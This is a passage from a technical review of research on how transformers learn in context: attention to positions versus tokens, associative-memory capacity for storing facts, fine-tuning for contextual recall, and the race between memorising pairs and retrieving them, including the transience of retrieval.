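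Cui and colleagues calculate the minimum of the training loss when the number of training sentences M and the dimension d are both very large. They find two solutions. In the positional one, q overlaps with the position markers and not with q*. In the one they call semantic, the reverse is true. The ratio M/d determines which solution has the lower loss, and the switch happens abruptly at a critical value. The more positional the target, the more data it takes to reach the switch. A likely reason is that the position markers are the same in every sentence, whereas q* consists of d unknown numbers that the model has to estimate.

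Attention was also an inefficient way to learn positions. Below the critical ratio, the attention layer had a higher test error than a plain linear layer that can use only positions, and it did better than the linear layer only at or above that ratio.

The calculation rests on an unproved assumption about the convergence of an auxiliary algorithm. It implies that the semantic solution becomes the better one with more data, but it does not show that training reaches the best solution. In the main experiments, gradient descent started close to one solution or the other. From random starting weights, it could reach either or get stuck elsewhere.

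### Tasks that need positions

In other tasks, matching tokens doesn't help, and the model must use position. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) train models on sequences of the form a b c a, where a, b and c are different tokens. The model must predict the last token, but no token repeats before it, so there is no match to find. The paper treats this as a simple logic task, similar to giving the first letter of a word.

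They prove that a one-layer model without positional information cannot solve it. At the third token, such a model gives the same output for a b c and b a c, because it treats the earlier tokens as an unordered set. The right answers are a and b, so the model can be right at most half the time. In experiments with 20 tokens, one-layer models were always right with position markers and reached 30% accuracy without them. Five-layer models without markers reached 89%. Deeper models can recover the order because the first token attends only to itself, while the second attends to both.

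The perfect scores were for new sequences whose first token had also started some of the training sequences. When Wibisono and Wang split the vocabulary so that no token started both training and test sequences, every model scored zero, with or without position markers. The first token is also the answer, so the test answers were tokens the models had seen in training but never as the right prediction, as in Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's failures. A one-layer model therefore needed positional information to handle new sequences, but that information wasn't enough when the answer had never been the right prediction in training.

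The same study shows that a positional rule can give wrong answers when the arrangement of tokens changes. Models trained on sequences like a b a c d c e f e learned to copy the token two places back. Given a b b c d d e f, they predicted e instead of f, which would continue the pattern. In another test, each training sentence began with one member of a word pair and ended with the other, with four unrelated words between them. When the prompt listed pairs side by side and ended with the first member of a new pair, accuracy was again close to zero.

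Wibisono and Wang prove both failures for any model with the lowest possible training loss. But the prompts that show these failures never occur in training, so the loss does not determine how the model responds to them. A model could follow the positional rule on training sequences and another rule after a b b. Wibisono and Wang assume in their proofs that the positional rule carries over, and the experiments support that assumption for small models with one or five layers.

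### Why position helps in one task and misleads in another

Position is useful when the task specifies where the answer is, as in "repeat the first token", and misleading when the answer's place is an accident of the training data. Training sequences on which the positional and token-matching rules give different answers would show which rule is correct. Without such sequences, the rule the model learns depends on which one training strengthens first and on which positional rules the model can express.

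Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, test the second factor on a task where the answer is always a fixed number of places before the query. They trained one-layer models on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With rotary encoding, which makes the positional part of a score depend only on the distance between two tokens, accuracy was 83% at length 48 when the answer was immediately before the query. With a learned marker for each position, accuracy fell to about 7% on longer sequences, compared with 5% for guessing. Training had never updated the markers beyond position 16.

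Rotary encoding should also make Kawata and colleagues' shortcut harder to learn. The answer lies ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so a single head that uses only distances cannot attend to the halfway point for every ℓ. If all the training gaps were equal, however, the distance would be constant and the shortcut would work again. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts remain under such encodings.

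Matching tokens does not depend on a fixed distance between them. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports a two-layer model trained to output the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. No rule based only on position and length can solve that task. The model reached 84% accuracy on sequences of length 60, which were longer than those in training.

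Matching tokens can also mislead a model. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings exactly. All three failed on a substantial share of strings that fitted easily in their contexts, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. On 1,000-token strings made by repeating a short block and then flipping some tokens at random, the models did worse the more of the repetition remained. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism like an induction head, which looks for an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent output and copies what came next. In a repetitive string, many stretches look alike, so the mechanism can copy from the wrong one.

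To copy a string, the model must attend to the corresponding place in the input, but the distance to that place depends on the string's length. Wen and colleagues changed the position encoding to give each token a row and a column, with a new row at every line break. The input and the copy then line up, so the right token is always at a fixed column offset in the row above. One-layer models with this encoding perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times the training length.

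## Storing pairs in the weights and using the context to select among them

An induction head can only return an answer that appears in the context, but many prompts don't contain the answer. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", a language model should continue with "Greece", which isn't in the prompt. The model must have stored the Parthenon's location in its weights, and it must use the two completed pairs to work out that the answer should be a country rather than a date or an architectural style. Theorists have mostly studied storage, lookup and selection in separate models.

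### How many pairs a matrix can hold

Gradient steps store pairs in a weight matrix as a sum of outer products. For K pairs, this associative memory is

W = Σ_x u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

where e(x) is the embedding of item x and u(f(x)) is the vector that stands for its answer. The model picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with We(x). Since d dimensions have room for only d orthogonal vectors, a matrix with d² numbers holds at most d pairs if the embeddings are orthogonal.

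Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that random embeddings raise the limit to d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Two random unit vectors have a dot product of size about 1/√d. The right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer's score is the sum of K small terms, one from each stored pair. Each term is a product of two such dot products, so it has size about 1/d and a random sign. The terms partly cancel, and their sum has size about √K/d, which stays well below 1 as long as K is well below d².

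For example, with d = 1,000 and K = 10,000, a typical wrong answer's score is about 0.1 in absolute value, and the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is about 0.4. The correct answer still scores well above that, even though the matrix holds ten times as many pairs as orthogonal embeddings would allow.

The theorem assumes that no two items share an answer. If there are only two possible answers, each of K/2 items adds a dot product of size 1/√d to the wrong answer's score. These add up to about √(K/2d), so K has to stay below roughly d. This matters for real facts, since many people share a birthplace.

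A feed-forward layer can store more pairs than d² if it is wide enough. In the construction of Nichani, Lee and Bietti, the layer's first matrix is random and its second matrix holds the pairs. Together they compute approximately

Σ_x′ u(f(x′)) (e(x) · e(x′))^k

Raising the dot products to the power k leaves the match at 1 and shrinks the near-matches. With d = 100 and k = 3, a near-match of 0.1 becomes 0.001. A higher power needs a wider layer, and a layer of width m can store about md pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. In training experiments on both kinds of memory, K log K grew in proportion to d² for the matrix and to md for the feed-forward layer, where K is the largest value with at least 99% accuracy.

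No way of storing the pairs can do much better. If each answer is a random choice among A possibilities, the weights need at least K log₂ A bits to reproduce K answers. A model too small to store every pair minimises its loss by storing the most frequent ones. If the frequency of the x-th most common pair falls as x^(−α), the lowest possible loss falls with the number of bits B as B^(1−α), so for α = 2 a model with twice the storage can at best halve its loss. How limited storage affects whether a model memorises or retrieves depends on training, which these bounds don't cover.

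### Facts with a subject and a relation

In a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris", the answer depends on both the subject and the relation. Nichani, Lee and Bietti model this with S subjects, R relations and one answer for each of the SR combinations. Each sequence contains a subject and a relation among random noise tokens, and the model must output the stored answer.

A transformer with a single attention layer can store the facts in two ways. In the first, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their embeddings, and a feed-forward layer stores an answer for each of the SR possible sums. The second has no feed-forward layer. Its value matrices link "France" to every answer about France and "capital" to every capital, so Paris is the only token that gets support from both. This assumes that no answer belongs to two relations. Perfect accuracy is possible when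 the parameters of either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer grow in proportion to SR, up to logarithmic factors. In trained models of many shapes, the number of facts stored was also proportional to the total number of parameters, and more attention weights could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti also followed the training of a simplified model with linear attention and orthogonal embeddings. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model learns from the relation first, and for a while it answers a question about France's capital with a random capital. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started at the value for a uniform guess over all answers. It then stayed for a time at log 8 (about 2.1), the value for a uniform guess over one relation's answers, before falling to zero. The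 theorem requires at least 128 subjects for these settings, so the plateau can also occur outside the conditions the proof covers.

The analysis above treats the embeddings as fixed, but in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let training change them. They construct a model in which each subject's embedding holds all R of its answers side by side, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one that matches the relation. The embedding dimension and the layer's width need to grow only in proportion to R log S, even when relations share answers.

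Storing the facts still takes roughly as many parameters as before, because there are S embeddings with about R log S numbers each. The facts are now in the embedding table, which the lower bound of Nichani, Lee and Bietti doesn't count. In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, gradient descent found solutions of this kind. The trained feed-forward layer, with its weights frozen, also worked on entirely new facts once the researchers had set the subject embeddings to match, which would have been impossible if the layer itself stored the facts.

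### Learning which token to look up

Capacity results show that suitable weights exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues study how much data gradient descent needs to find them. Each sequence has n random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and one token, at a random position, is informative. The correct output is that token's label under a fixed one-to-one pairing, so there are K = V pairs to store. Attention has to find the informative token, and the next layer has to map it to its label.

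A marker vector identifies the informative token. The model adds the marker when it computes attention scores, but not when it copies the token's content. The marker stands in for the work of an earlier layer, similar to the previous-token embedding in the one-layer proofs about induction heads. The token embeddings are random vectors of dimension d, which is smaller than V. The simpler version of the model uses a d × d value matrix to turn the attention output into label scores. The other version uses a feed-forward layer of width m, with fixed random input weights and md trained output weights.

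Training starts with the trained weights at zero and takes three gradient steps, all on the same M sequences.

1. A small step on the output weights. As in the calculation for one trigger, this links each label weakly to the right token, whose share of the average is only 1/n.
2. A large step on the key-query matrix. This raises the score of the marker, the only thing that all informative tokens have in common.
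3. A large step on the output weights. If attention now selects the marked token, this step stores clean pairs.

Success depends on step 2. Besides the marker's score, that step gives every token in the vocabulary a small accidental score, and the large step size amplifies whichever is greater. Vural and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100% as V grows if, up to logarithmic factors,

1/(Vn²) ≳ 1/(M√n · d · min(d, n)) + 1/(M√(Vd) · min(d, n)) + 1/(Md√m)

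The left side is the signal, which is the score that step 2 gives the marker. The factor 1/V appears because each label accounts for one sequence in V. One factor of 1/n comes from the right token's small share in step 1, and the other comes from the small weight that uniform attention gives that token in step 2.

The first term on the right is gradient noise. In a finite sample, step 1 also links labels to tokens that happened to be in the same sequences. Because the embeddings overlap, these accidental links also affect the scores of other tokens.

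The next term is the mean bias. The token embeddings do not average exactly to zero, so every sequence contains a little of their average vector. Step 1 links this vector to whichever labels were slightly too frequent in the sample, and tokens that resemble the average then get higher or lower scores than they should. Vural and colleagues suggest that a normalisation layer might remove this term.

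The last term is noise from the feed-forward layer's random input weights. It shrinks as the layer gets wider and is absent from the version without a feed-forward layer.

All three error terms fall as M or d grows, so more data can make up for a smaller model, and a larger model can make up for less data. A longer context shrinks the signal faster than it shrinks any of the errors.

### What a longer sequence costs

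When V = 10,000 in the version without a feed-forward layer, the capacity limit requires d² to be at least V, so d must be at least 100. The training data needs at least 10,000 sequences to include every token as the informative one. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

With n = 1,000 and both quantities at their minimum, the signal is 10⁻¹⁰, the gradient noise is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the mean bias is 10⁻⁹, so the signal is too weak by a factor of ten. Using ten times as much data would correct this, as would raising d to 464, which means about 21 times as many weights.

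| Context length n | Weights needed with 10,000 sequences | Sequences needed with 10,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 215,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 4 million | 900,000 |

Sequences can grow to a length of about V^(5/8), which is 316 here, without requiring more data or weights. Beyond that, the required data grows as n² and the required number of weights as n^(8/3), as long as d stays below n.

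A feed-forward layer allows smaller embeddings but makes long sequences harder to handle. With width m = d² and n = 100, learning from 10,000 sequences requires a million trained weights. Reducing the weights to 10,000, with 22-dimensional embeddings, requires about 215,000 sequences. Without the layer, the model can handle n = 100 with 10,000 sequences and 10,000 trained weights.

Experiments with the three-step procedure gave growth rates similar to those predicted. With n proportional to V and M proportional to V log V, the number of weights needed by the simpler model grew as V^2.02, against a predicted V². Increasing M to V^1.5 lowered the exponent to 1.42, against a predicted 1.32. These fits used the smallest d at which accuracy reached 10 to 15%, so they test how the requirements grow but not the theorem's guarantee of near-perfect accuracy.

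Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that uses each sequence only through a noisy version of its average token vector and that vector's products with itself. This is the information the key-query gradient uses at the start. Such a method fails with non-vanishing probability if M is below about V · min(1, n/d²). The bound confirms that a larger d can reduce the need for data and a larger n can increase it. But it is never more than about V sequences, which are needed anyway for every token to appear, so it doesn't establish that the requirements in the table are unavoidable.

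Longer training suggests that they are not. Vural and colleagues trained the simpler model for 16 passes over the data with Adam. After one pass, the growth in required weights was close to the three-step prediction. By the end it was close to the capacity limit, even with n proportional to V, and smaller batches improved it further. More data and shorter sequences still helped throughout. These runs also included layer normalisation, which the theory leaves out, so longer training may not be the only cause of the improvement.

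### When the context only reveals the relation

In the tasks so far, the input specifies what to look up. The Parthenon prompt gives the subject, but the model must infer the relation from the completed pairs. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has learned the facts can do this without further training.

The researchers invented 256 subjects with eight attributes each, such as a country and a year of construction. Each pretraining sequence stated several attributes of one subject, with 80 filler tokens before each attribute. The statistics of these tokens depended on the type of attribute, so they played the role of phrases like "is located in". A two-layer transformer learned to predict the attributes well, first getting the type right and then the exact attribute, the same order as in the relation-first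 plateau. The researchers then gave it lists of subject-attribute pairs with no filler, and its accuracy was near zero.

The pretraining data explains the failure. The filler always revealed the attribute type, so the model needed no other clue. Earlier attributes could not provide one either, because the researchers drew each attribute's type independently, so a country earlier in the sequence did not make another country more likely. Ordinary text contains lists whose entries all have the same relation, so the result may not carry over to language models pretrained on the web.

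Vasudeva and colleagues next fine-tuned the model (trained it further on narrower data) on lists of pairs that covered only half of the subjects. The model then also answered correctly for the other half, whose attributes had appeared only in pretraining. Fine-tuning worked about as well on a different format, in which one to five filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute. These were too few to identify the type reliably, so the model had to infer the type from the other pairs.

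### What fine-tuning changes

To explain the transfer, Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that has no feed-forward layer and uses a single relation token in place of the filler. The model stores its facts in two attention heads.

- The relation head attends to the relation token and raises the scores of all attributes of that type. For "country", it raises Greece, Italy and Canada.
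- The subject head attends to the subject and lowers the scores of all attributes that do not belong to it. For the Parthenon, it lowers Italy and Canada but leaves Greece alone.

Greece ends up with a score of 1. The other countries score 0, as do the Parthenon's other attributes, and everything else scores −1.

A list of pairs contains no relation token for the relation head to attend to. Fine-tuning trains this head to attend instead to the attributes in the context and to link each one to all attributes of the same type, so that Canada and Italy raise the score of every country. The subject head's stored facts do not change, so the skill carries over to subjects absent from fine-tuning.

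Vasudeva and colleagues prove that one or two gradient steps on each of three matrices are enough to produce this change and give perfect accuracy on all subjects. The proof starts from hand-built pretrained weights and uses the population loss. The key-query matrix of the relation head needs two steps because its first gradient is zero. As in the earlier one-layer proofs, the output has to learn first. Here it learns to link attributes of the same type.

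The theorem also requires every attribute, but not every subject, to occur in fine-tuning. Consistent with this, in experiments with 32 or 64 fine-tuning subjects, accuracy on the remaining subjects rose with the number of different attributes in the fine-tuning data.

One-layer models pretrained on 2,048 subjects transferred less well after fine-tuning than models pretrained on 256, although both recalled their facts without error. The heads of the models pretrained on 2,048 subjects matched the two roles less closely. In the two-layer model, however, more pretraining subjects improved the result. The mechanism also varied between runs. Some random seeds led to a subject head that raises the subject's own attributes, as in the construction of Nichani, Lee and Bietti.

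### Inferring a relation from two pairs

In Vasudeva and colleagues' data, an attribute reveals its type, because Italy can only be a country. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which relations share their answers. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, while Alice was born in New York and works in Boston. The answer to the prompt "Jack Boston, Alice New York, Bob" is then Bob's birthplace, while the answer to "Jack New York, Alice Boston, Bob" is the city where he works. Both prompts contain the same names and cities, so a model can't tell them apart without using how the names and cities are paired.

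The model has one attention layer and a feed-forward memory that Huang and colleagues build by hand and keep frozen. Given the sum of the embeddings of any two members of a subject-relation-answer triple, the memory returns the third. The input is two completed pairs, a new subject and an end marker. The model first outputs the relation, which is appended to the input, and then outputs the answer. Fine-tuning supervises both outputs. In the proof, it changes only 13 attention scores, six for the positions used in the first output and seven for those used in the second.

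Let v₁ to v₅ be the attention on the two pairs and the new subject. The memory squares its inputs, so the correct relation gets the score

(v₁ + v₂)² + (v₃ + v₄)² + v₅²

and a relation that swaps the two answers, as "works in" does here, gets

(v₁ + v₄)² + (v₂ + v₃)² + v₅²

The difference is 2(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄), which is zero if both pairs get the same attention. The model also can't ignore one of the pairs, because another relation may agree with the other pair. The scores below are for three subjects, three answers and all six possible relations.

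| Relation | Both pairs equally (¼ on each token) | Unequal pairs (⅓, ⅓, ⅙, ⅙) | One pair only (½, ½, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Swaps the two answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with the first pair only | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Only the middle pattern gives the correct relation a higher score than the others. Huang and colleagues call this pattern pairwise attention, because the two tokens of a pair get equal weight while the two pairs get different weights. The difference in scores is small, so they divide all scores by a small constant, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, the middle pattern gives the correct relation a probability of about 99%.

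For three subjects, they prove that training reaches such a pattern in two stages. Attention first moves away from the new subject and the end marker and spreads evenly over the two pairs, so the model cannot distinguish the correct relation from the swapped one. The two pairs have played identical roles so far, so gradient descent cannot favour either. A small random change to the weights breaks this symmetry, and further steps widen the resulting difference.

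Pairwise attention first delivers a mixture of the pairs in the context, which the memory can convert into a relation. The new subject gets almost no attention at this stage. The model then attends to the new subject, whose embedding combines with the relation to look up the answer. Unlike an induction head, this mechanism has no step that compares tokens in the context with each other. The attention scores in the proof depend on position alone, so the learned solution is tied to the format of the prompt.

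### Why a handful of sequences can be enough

For larger numbers of subjects S, Huang and colleagues prove that the fine-tuned model reaches at least 99% accuracy on all possible sequences, using a number of training sequences that grows only as a power of log S. The attention pattern in this proof is less extreme, with weights that stay close to uniform and only slightly favour one pair, but the low temperature amplifies this small preference enough to give the right answer. The proof assumes that two pairs are always enough to identify the relation, and that a constant fraction of sequences have a swapped relation or another near-miss.

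In experiments, fine-tuning on eight sequences was often enough for high accuracy on the relation, and the answer step was then always perfect. Vural and colleagues' task needs far more, at least about V log V sequences, because training has to store every pair. Here the pairs are already stored, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model how to use them.

This model needs the supervised relation step. Huang and colleagues prove for the three-subject case that a model that has to answer directly cannot exceed one-third accuracy, whatever its attention weights are. With no relation in the input, the memory gives each of the three answers the same score, v₁² + v₃² + v₅², so the model can only guess. The proof covers only this small case with the hand-built memory, and a second layer might infer the relation internally. Ravfogel and colleagues find that writing out intermediate answers also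 helps with questions that take several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". In their constructions, a one-layer model that does this can stay small. A model that answers at once needs either a feed-forward layer as wide as the number of facts or an embedding dimension that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

These models also differ in what knowledge they assume is stored. Vural and colleagues begin with no stored pairs, but their marker already identifies the token to look up. Vasudeva and colleagues' theorem assumes that every subject's attributes are already stored, along with a list of the attributes of each type. Huang and colleagues assume the most, because their memory can also recover the relation from a subject and an answer. A memory trained only to answer questions might not be able to do this. Huang and colleagues did obtain the pairwise pattern with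 a memory learned in pretraining, but that pretraining required the model to predict all three members of each triple.

### A related account tested on a language model

In all these models, the context narrows down what the query should look up. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, express this directly as a sum. Each stored memory gets a score for how well it matches the query, plus λ times a score, the gate, for how well it fits the context. A softmax then selects among the N memories. If the right memory leads its closest rival by Δ_q on the query and by Δ_c on the gate, it gets a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

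Δ_q + λΔ_c ≥ (1/β) ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε)

where β multiplies all the scores, as match strength does in the retrieval formula. With 1,000 memories, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the total lead has to be about 9.1. If the context contributes 4 of this, the query needs to supply only 5.1.

Choraria and colleagues tested a simplified version on the language model Llama-3-8B. They treated the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens as the stored memories. For the context, they recorded the model's internal state for each query with and without worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the difference over many queries. They then added a multiple of this average to the state for a query without examples. With the best layer and multiple found in a search, this gave about 86% accuracy on a two-way sentiment task, compared with about 95% when the model saw the examples.

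On prompts such as "the capital of France is", a context vector built from correct examples strengthened the right answer, and one built from wrong examples moved probability to other answers. These results support the idea that examples act largely as a shared shift towards the relevant answers. They are weaker evidence for the full theory, because the tested version omits two of its main parts, the competition between similar memories and the feedback from retrieval to the gate. The theory also does not cover training, so it does not explain how a model would acquire such a gate.

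## Memorising and retrieving as a race during training

Training data often repeats the same pairs, and every context also includes the pair the query needs. A model can then lower its loss by memorising the pairs or by learning to retrieve them from the context. Which it does depends on K, the number of distinct pairs in the training data, and the switch from memorising to retrieving is abrupt as K grows. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, with 100 pairs per context, a one-layer transformer trained on far fewer than 10,000 distinct pairs memorises them and guesses on new ones. One trained on far more than 10,000 handles new pairs almost perfectly, but guesses when the query's item is missing from the context.

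Nguyen and Reddy argue that a model trained on many pairs learns retrieval because of how long memorising takes. Memorising takes longer as the number of pairs, K, grows, while learning to match takes the same time for any K, so above some K the model learns to match before it has finished memorising. The more obvious explanation is limited capacity, since a network can store only so many pairs and past that point only retrieval can reduce the loss.

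### Two parts that add up

Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network with 512 units per hidden layer. To analyse it, they replace it with a simpler model whose logit for the answer +1 is a sum of two terms:

z = φ(x_q) + w Σ_j a_j y_j

The feed-forward term φ takes only the query item x_q as input, so it can only memorise. The attention term averages the answers y_j in the context, using weights a_j that depend on the match strength β, and multiplies the result by an output weight w. Retrieval requires both β and w to be large.

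Nguyen and Reddy assume this clean split rather than derive it from the full transformer. In its favour, the simpler model reproduces the sharp threshold in K and the sudden appearance and later disappearance of retrieval.

While β and w are small, the loss is approximately

L ≈ L_FF − (c₁/n)(e^β w − c₂w²/2)

Here L_FF is the loss of the feed-forward network on its own, and c₁ is the average probability it gives to the wrong answer. This probability starts at ½ and falls to 0 as the network memorises the K pairs. The quantity c₂ rises from ½ to 1 and matters much less. The attention term is smaller by a factor of n, so at first the feed-forward network memorises as if there were no attention layer.

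Gradient descent on this loss gives

dw/dt = (c₁/n)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/n) w e^β

At β = 0 and w = 0, β does not change, but w grows at a rate of c₁/n because the majority answer in the context is slightly informative even without matching. Once w is positive, β starts to rise, and the factor e^β then speeds up the growth of both. Retrieval therefore develops very slowly for a long time and then appears suddenly.

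Both rates are proportional to c₁, which falls as the feed-forward network memorises. When the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.9, c₁ is 0.1 and retrieval learns five times more slowly than at the start. Memorisation slows retrieval by removing the errors that retrieval would have learned from, not by competing with it for weights.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds the same effect in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Learning concentrates on four directions in the weights. Three make up an induction head, and the fourth stores pairs. The fourth grows first, leaving the others with little gradient.

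### How long each part takes

If the feed-forward network memorised nothing, c₁ would stay at ½. Starting from w = 0 and a small initial match strength β₀, retrieval would then appear after a time of about

√(2π) · n e^(−β₀) ≈ 2.5 n e^(−β₀)

up to a constant that depends on the step size. The time is proportional to the context length, as it would be in the item-answer task of Muşat and colleagues with a cross-entropy loss.

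Memorisation slows the learning of retrieval. Nguyen and Reddy define an effective time I_K(t), which is twice the integral of c₁ up to time t, and retrieval appears when I_K reaches 2.5 n e^(−β₀). The final value I_K(∞) is the total learning time that memorisation leaves for retrieval. If the network can never store all the pairs, I_K grows without limit and retrieval eventually appears, which is the capacity explanation. If I_K(∞) is finite, retrieval appears only if I_K reaches the threshold before it levels off.

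To find out which case applies, they trained the feed-forward network alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. I_K(∞) was finite across this range and grew as K^0.7. With a threshold of 10,000 pairs, this implies that 1,000 pairs leave only a fifth of the time that retrieval needs, while 50,000 pairs leave about three times what it needs. The network memorised 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because it has hundreds of thousands of weights and each answer is a single bit.

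### Changing retrieval without changing storage

In the full one-layer transformer, Nguyen and Reddy found that the threshold number of pairs grows with context length n as n^1.41, so doubling the context length raises it about 2.7 times. The speed account predicts a similar exponent, 1/0.7 or 1.43, because retrieval takes longer to learn in a longer context and more pairs are needed to keep memorisation from finishing first. If capacity set the threshold, context length would not affect it, because the feed-forward term receives only the query and can store the same number of pairs at any context length.

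Differences between random seeds also separate the two explanations. The initial match strength appears in an exponent, so a run that starts at β₀ = −0.2 takes 1.5 times as long to learn retrieval as one that starts at 0.2. Near the threshold, some runs should learn retrieval in time and others should not. Few should learn it late, because I_K(t) flattens out as memorisation nears completion. In about 250 runs near K = 9,666, the model learned to retrieve early or not at all, with few cases in between.

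In the most informative test, Nguyen and Reddy changed only the labels, giving each context exactly 50 answers of each kind so that no majority answer could start moving w. The term e^β in the first equation then becomes e^β − 1, and β and w stay at 0 if both start there. From nearby starting points, β and w can both grow, which leads to retrieval, or both become negative.

With negative values, the model attends to everything except the match and then reverses the sign of the result. This helps slightly, because 50 of the other 99 pairs have the wrong answer and only 49 have the right one, but the signal is much weaker than with retrieval. At K = 31,336, three times the usual threshold, many runs on balanced contexts never learned to retrieve. The number of pairs and the network were unchanged, so a lack of capacity can't explain these failures.

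### Why retrieval can fade

Retrieval can also disappear again if training continues, which researchers call transience. Singh and several of the same co-authors whose later paper appears below reported it in 2023. In Nguyen and Reddy's model it requires a penalty on large weights, a common addition to the training loss. Once the model retrieves, its loss is approximately

L ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty on w, and c₃ is the average of e^(−φ) over the training pairs, φ being the logit that the feed-forward network gives the right answer. Without the penalty, w would go on increasing forever, more and more slowly, and retrieval would last. With it, w settles where w e^w = c₃/λ. Memorisation continues in the background, slowed by the factor e^(−w), and as c₃ falls, so does w. For λ = 0.001, the equation gives these values.

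| c₃ (falls as the network memorises) | Output weight w | Probability that retrieval alone gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on new pairs should fall sooner than the last column suggests, because a feed-forward network that has memorised its training pairs also produces large logits with random signs for new items.

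After retrieval appears, the model predicts a memorisation loss of about minus half the logarithm of the retrieval loss, so a retrieval loss of 0.01 implies a memorisation loss of 2.3. The loss on the retrieval test is about e^(−w). On the memorisation test, the query's item is missing, so attention settles on an unrelated item. That item has the wrong answer half the time, and each wrong answer gives a loss of about w, so the average is about w/2. Runs of the full transformer followed the predicted curve closely. Retrieval was transient in these runs only if the attention weights were penalised more heavily than the feed-forward network. Raising the attention penalty made retrieval fade sooner, and a strong enough penalty prevented it from appearing.

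Transience also occurs in other tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same gradual switch from using the context to using the weights in a five-class classification task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that low task diversity led to immediate memorisation, moderate diversity to transience, and high diversity often to lasting generalisation. Turnbull and Simon also derive transience for kernel regression, as a stage before the learner has fully fitted its training data, so transience doesn't require changes in attention.

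### Strategies that share parts

In-context learning can be transient even without a penalty on weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found transience in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, and they list no such penalty in their training settings. The task used 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 images and one fixed label per class. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then a query image from the same class as one of them.

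The model learned to retrieve and later switched to what Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. It had memorised which label belongs to which class, but could use this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the context. When the right label was missing from the context, the trained model's accuracy was only 0.08%, against a chance level of 0.008%. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the model picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

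The two strategies use the same second layer. During retrieval, the two layers work as an induction head, and first-layer heads at the label positions attend to the image just before the label. Later, these heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into something like a typical image of its class, which the second layer can find with the matching operation it already has.

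They tested this by swapping weights between stages of training. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model barely changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning. Freezing the first layer at any stage stopped the shift from one strategy to the other.

Because the strategies share a layer, the slower one can help the faster one. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so that only retrieval could work, training stalled on a long plateau. It progressed quickly once they supplied the second layer from the end of an ordinary run. Second layers from a run in which only the later strategy could work also helped, but only if taken from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Before that the layer had learned too little, and after that it was probably too specialised. The chance to memorise therefore speeds up the learning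 of retrieval in this model, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model it can only slow it down.

The later strategy can develop without retrieval, though. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, retrieval never appeared, but the later strategy still developed at about the usual pace.

### A small model of the trade-off

To explain both the help and the rivalry, Singh and colleagues propose a loss on four vectors a, b, c and d:

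L = (R + μ) · S + ρ‖a‖²‖d‖²

R represents retrieval and is the squared error of a ⊗ b ⊗ c against a fixed target. S represents the later strategy and is the same error for d ⊗ b ⊗ c. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, so learning either strategy improves them for both. The last term, which is zero only if a or d is zero, represents the competition for the first layer.

Because of the multiplication, either strategy lowers the loss, but when μ is positive, only the one learned later can bring it to zero. In simulations, a and the shared vectors had 20 components and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. Retrieval appeared first, and a then shrank back to zero as d developed. With μ = 0, either strategy could reach zero loss, and retrieval, which was learned faster, stayed.

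Singh and colleagues reasoned that retrieval was at a disadvantage because it has to match one image to a different image of the same character, while the later strategy matches images to fixed labels. They therefore ran an experiment in which the relevant image in the context was identical to the query image. Retrieval then lasted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer, although each class still had a fixed label to memorise. The toy model does not derive μ from the data, so the argument for using identical images was an informed guess that turned out to be right.

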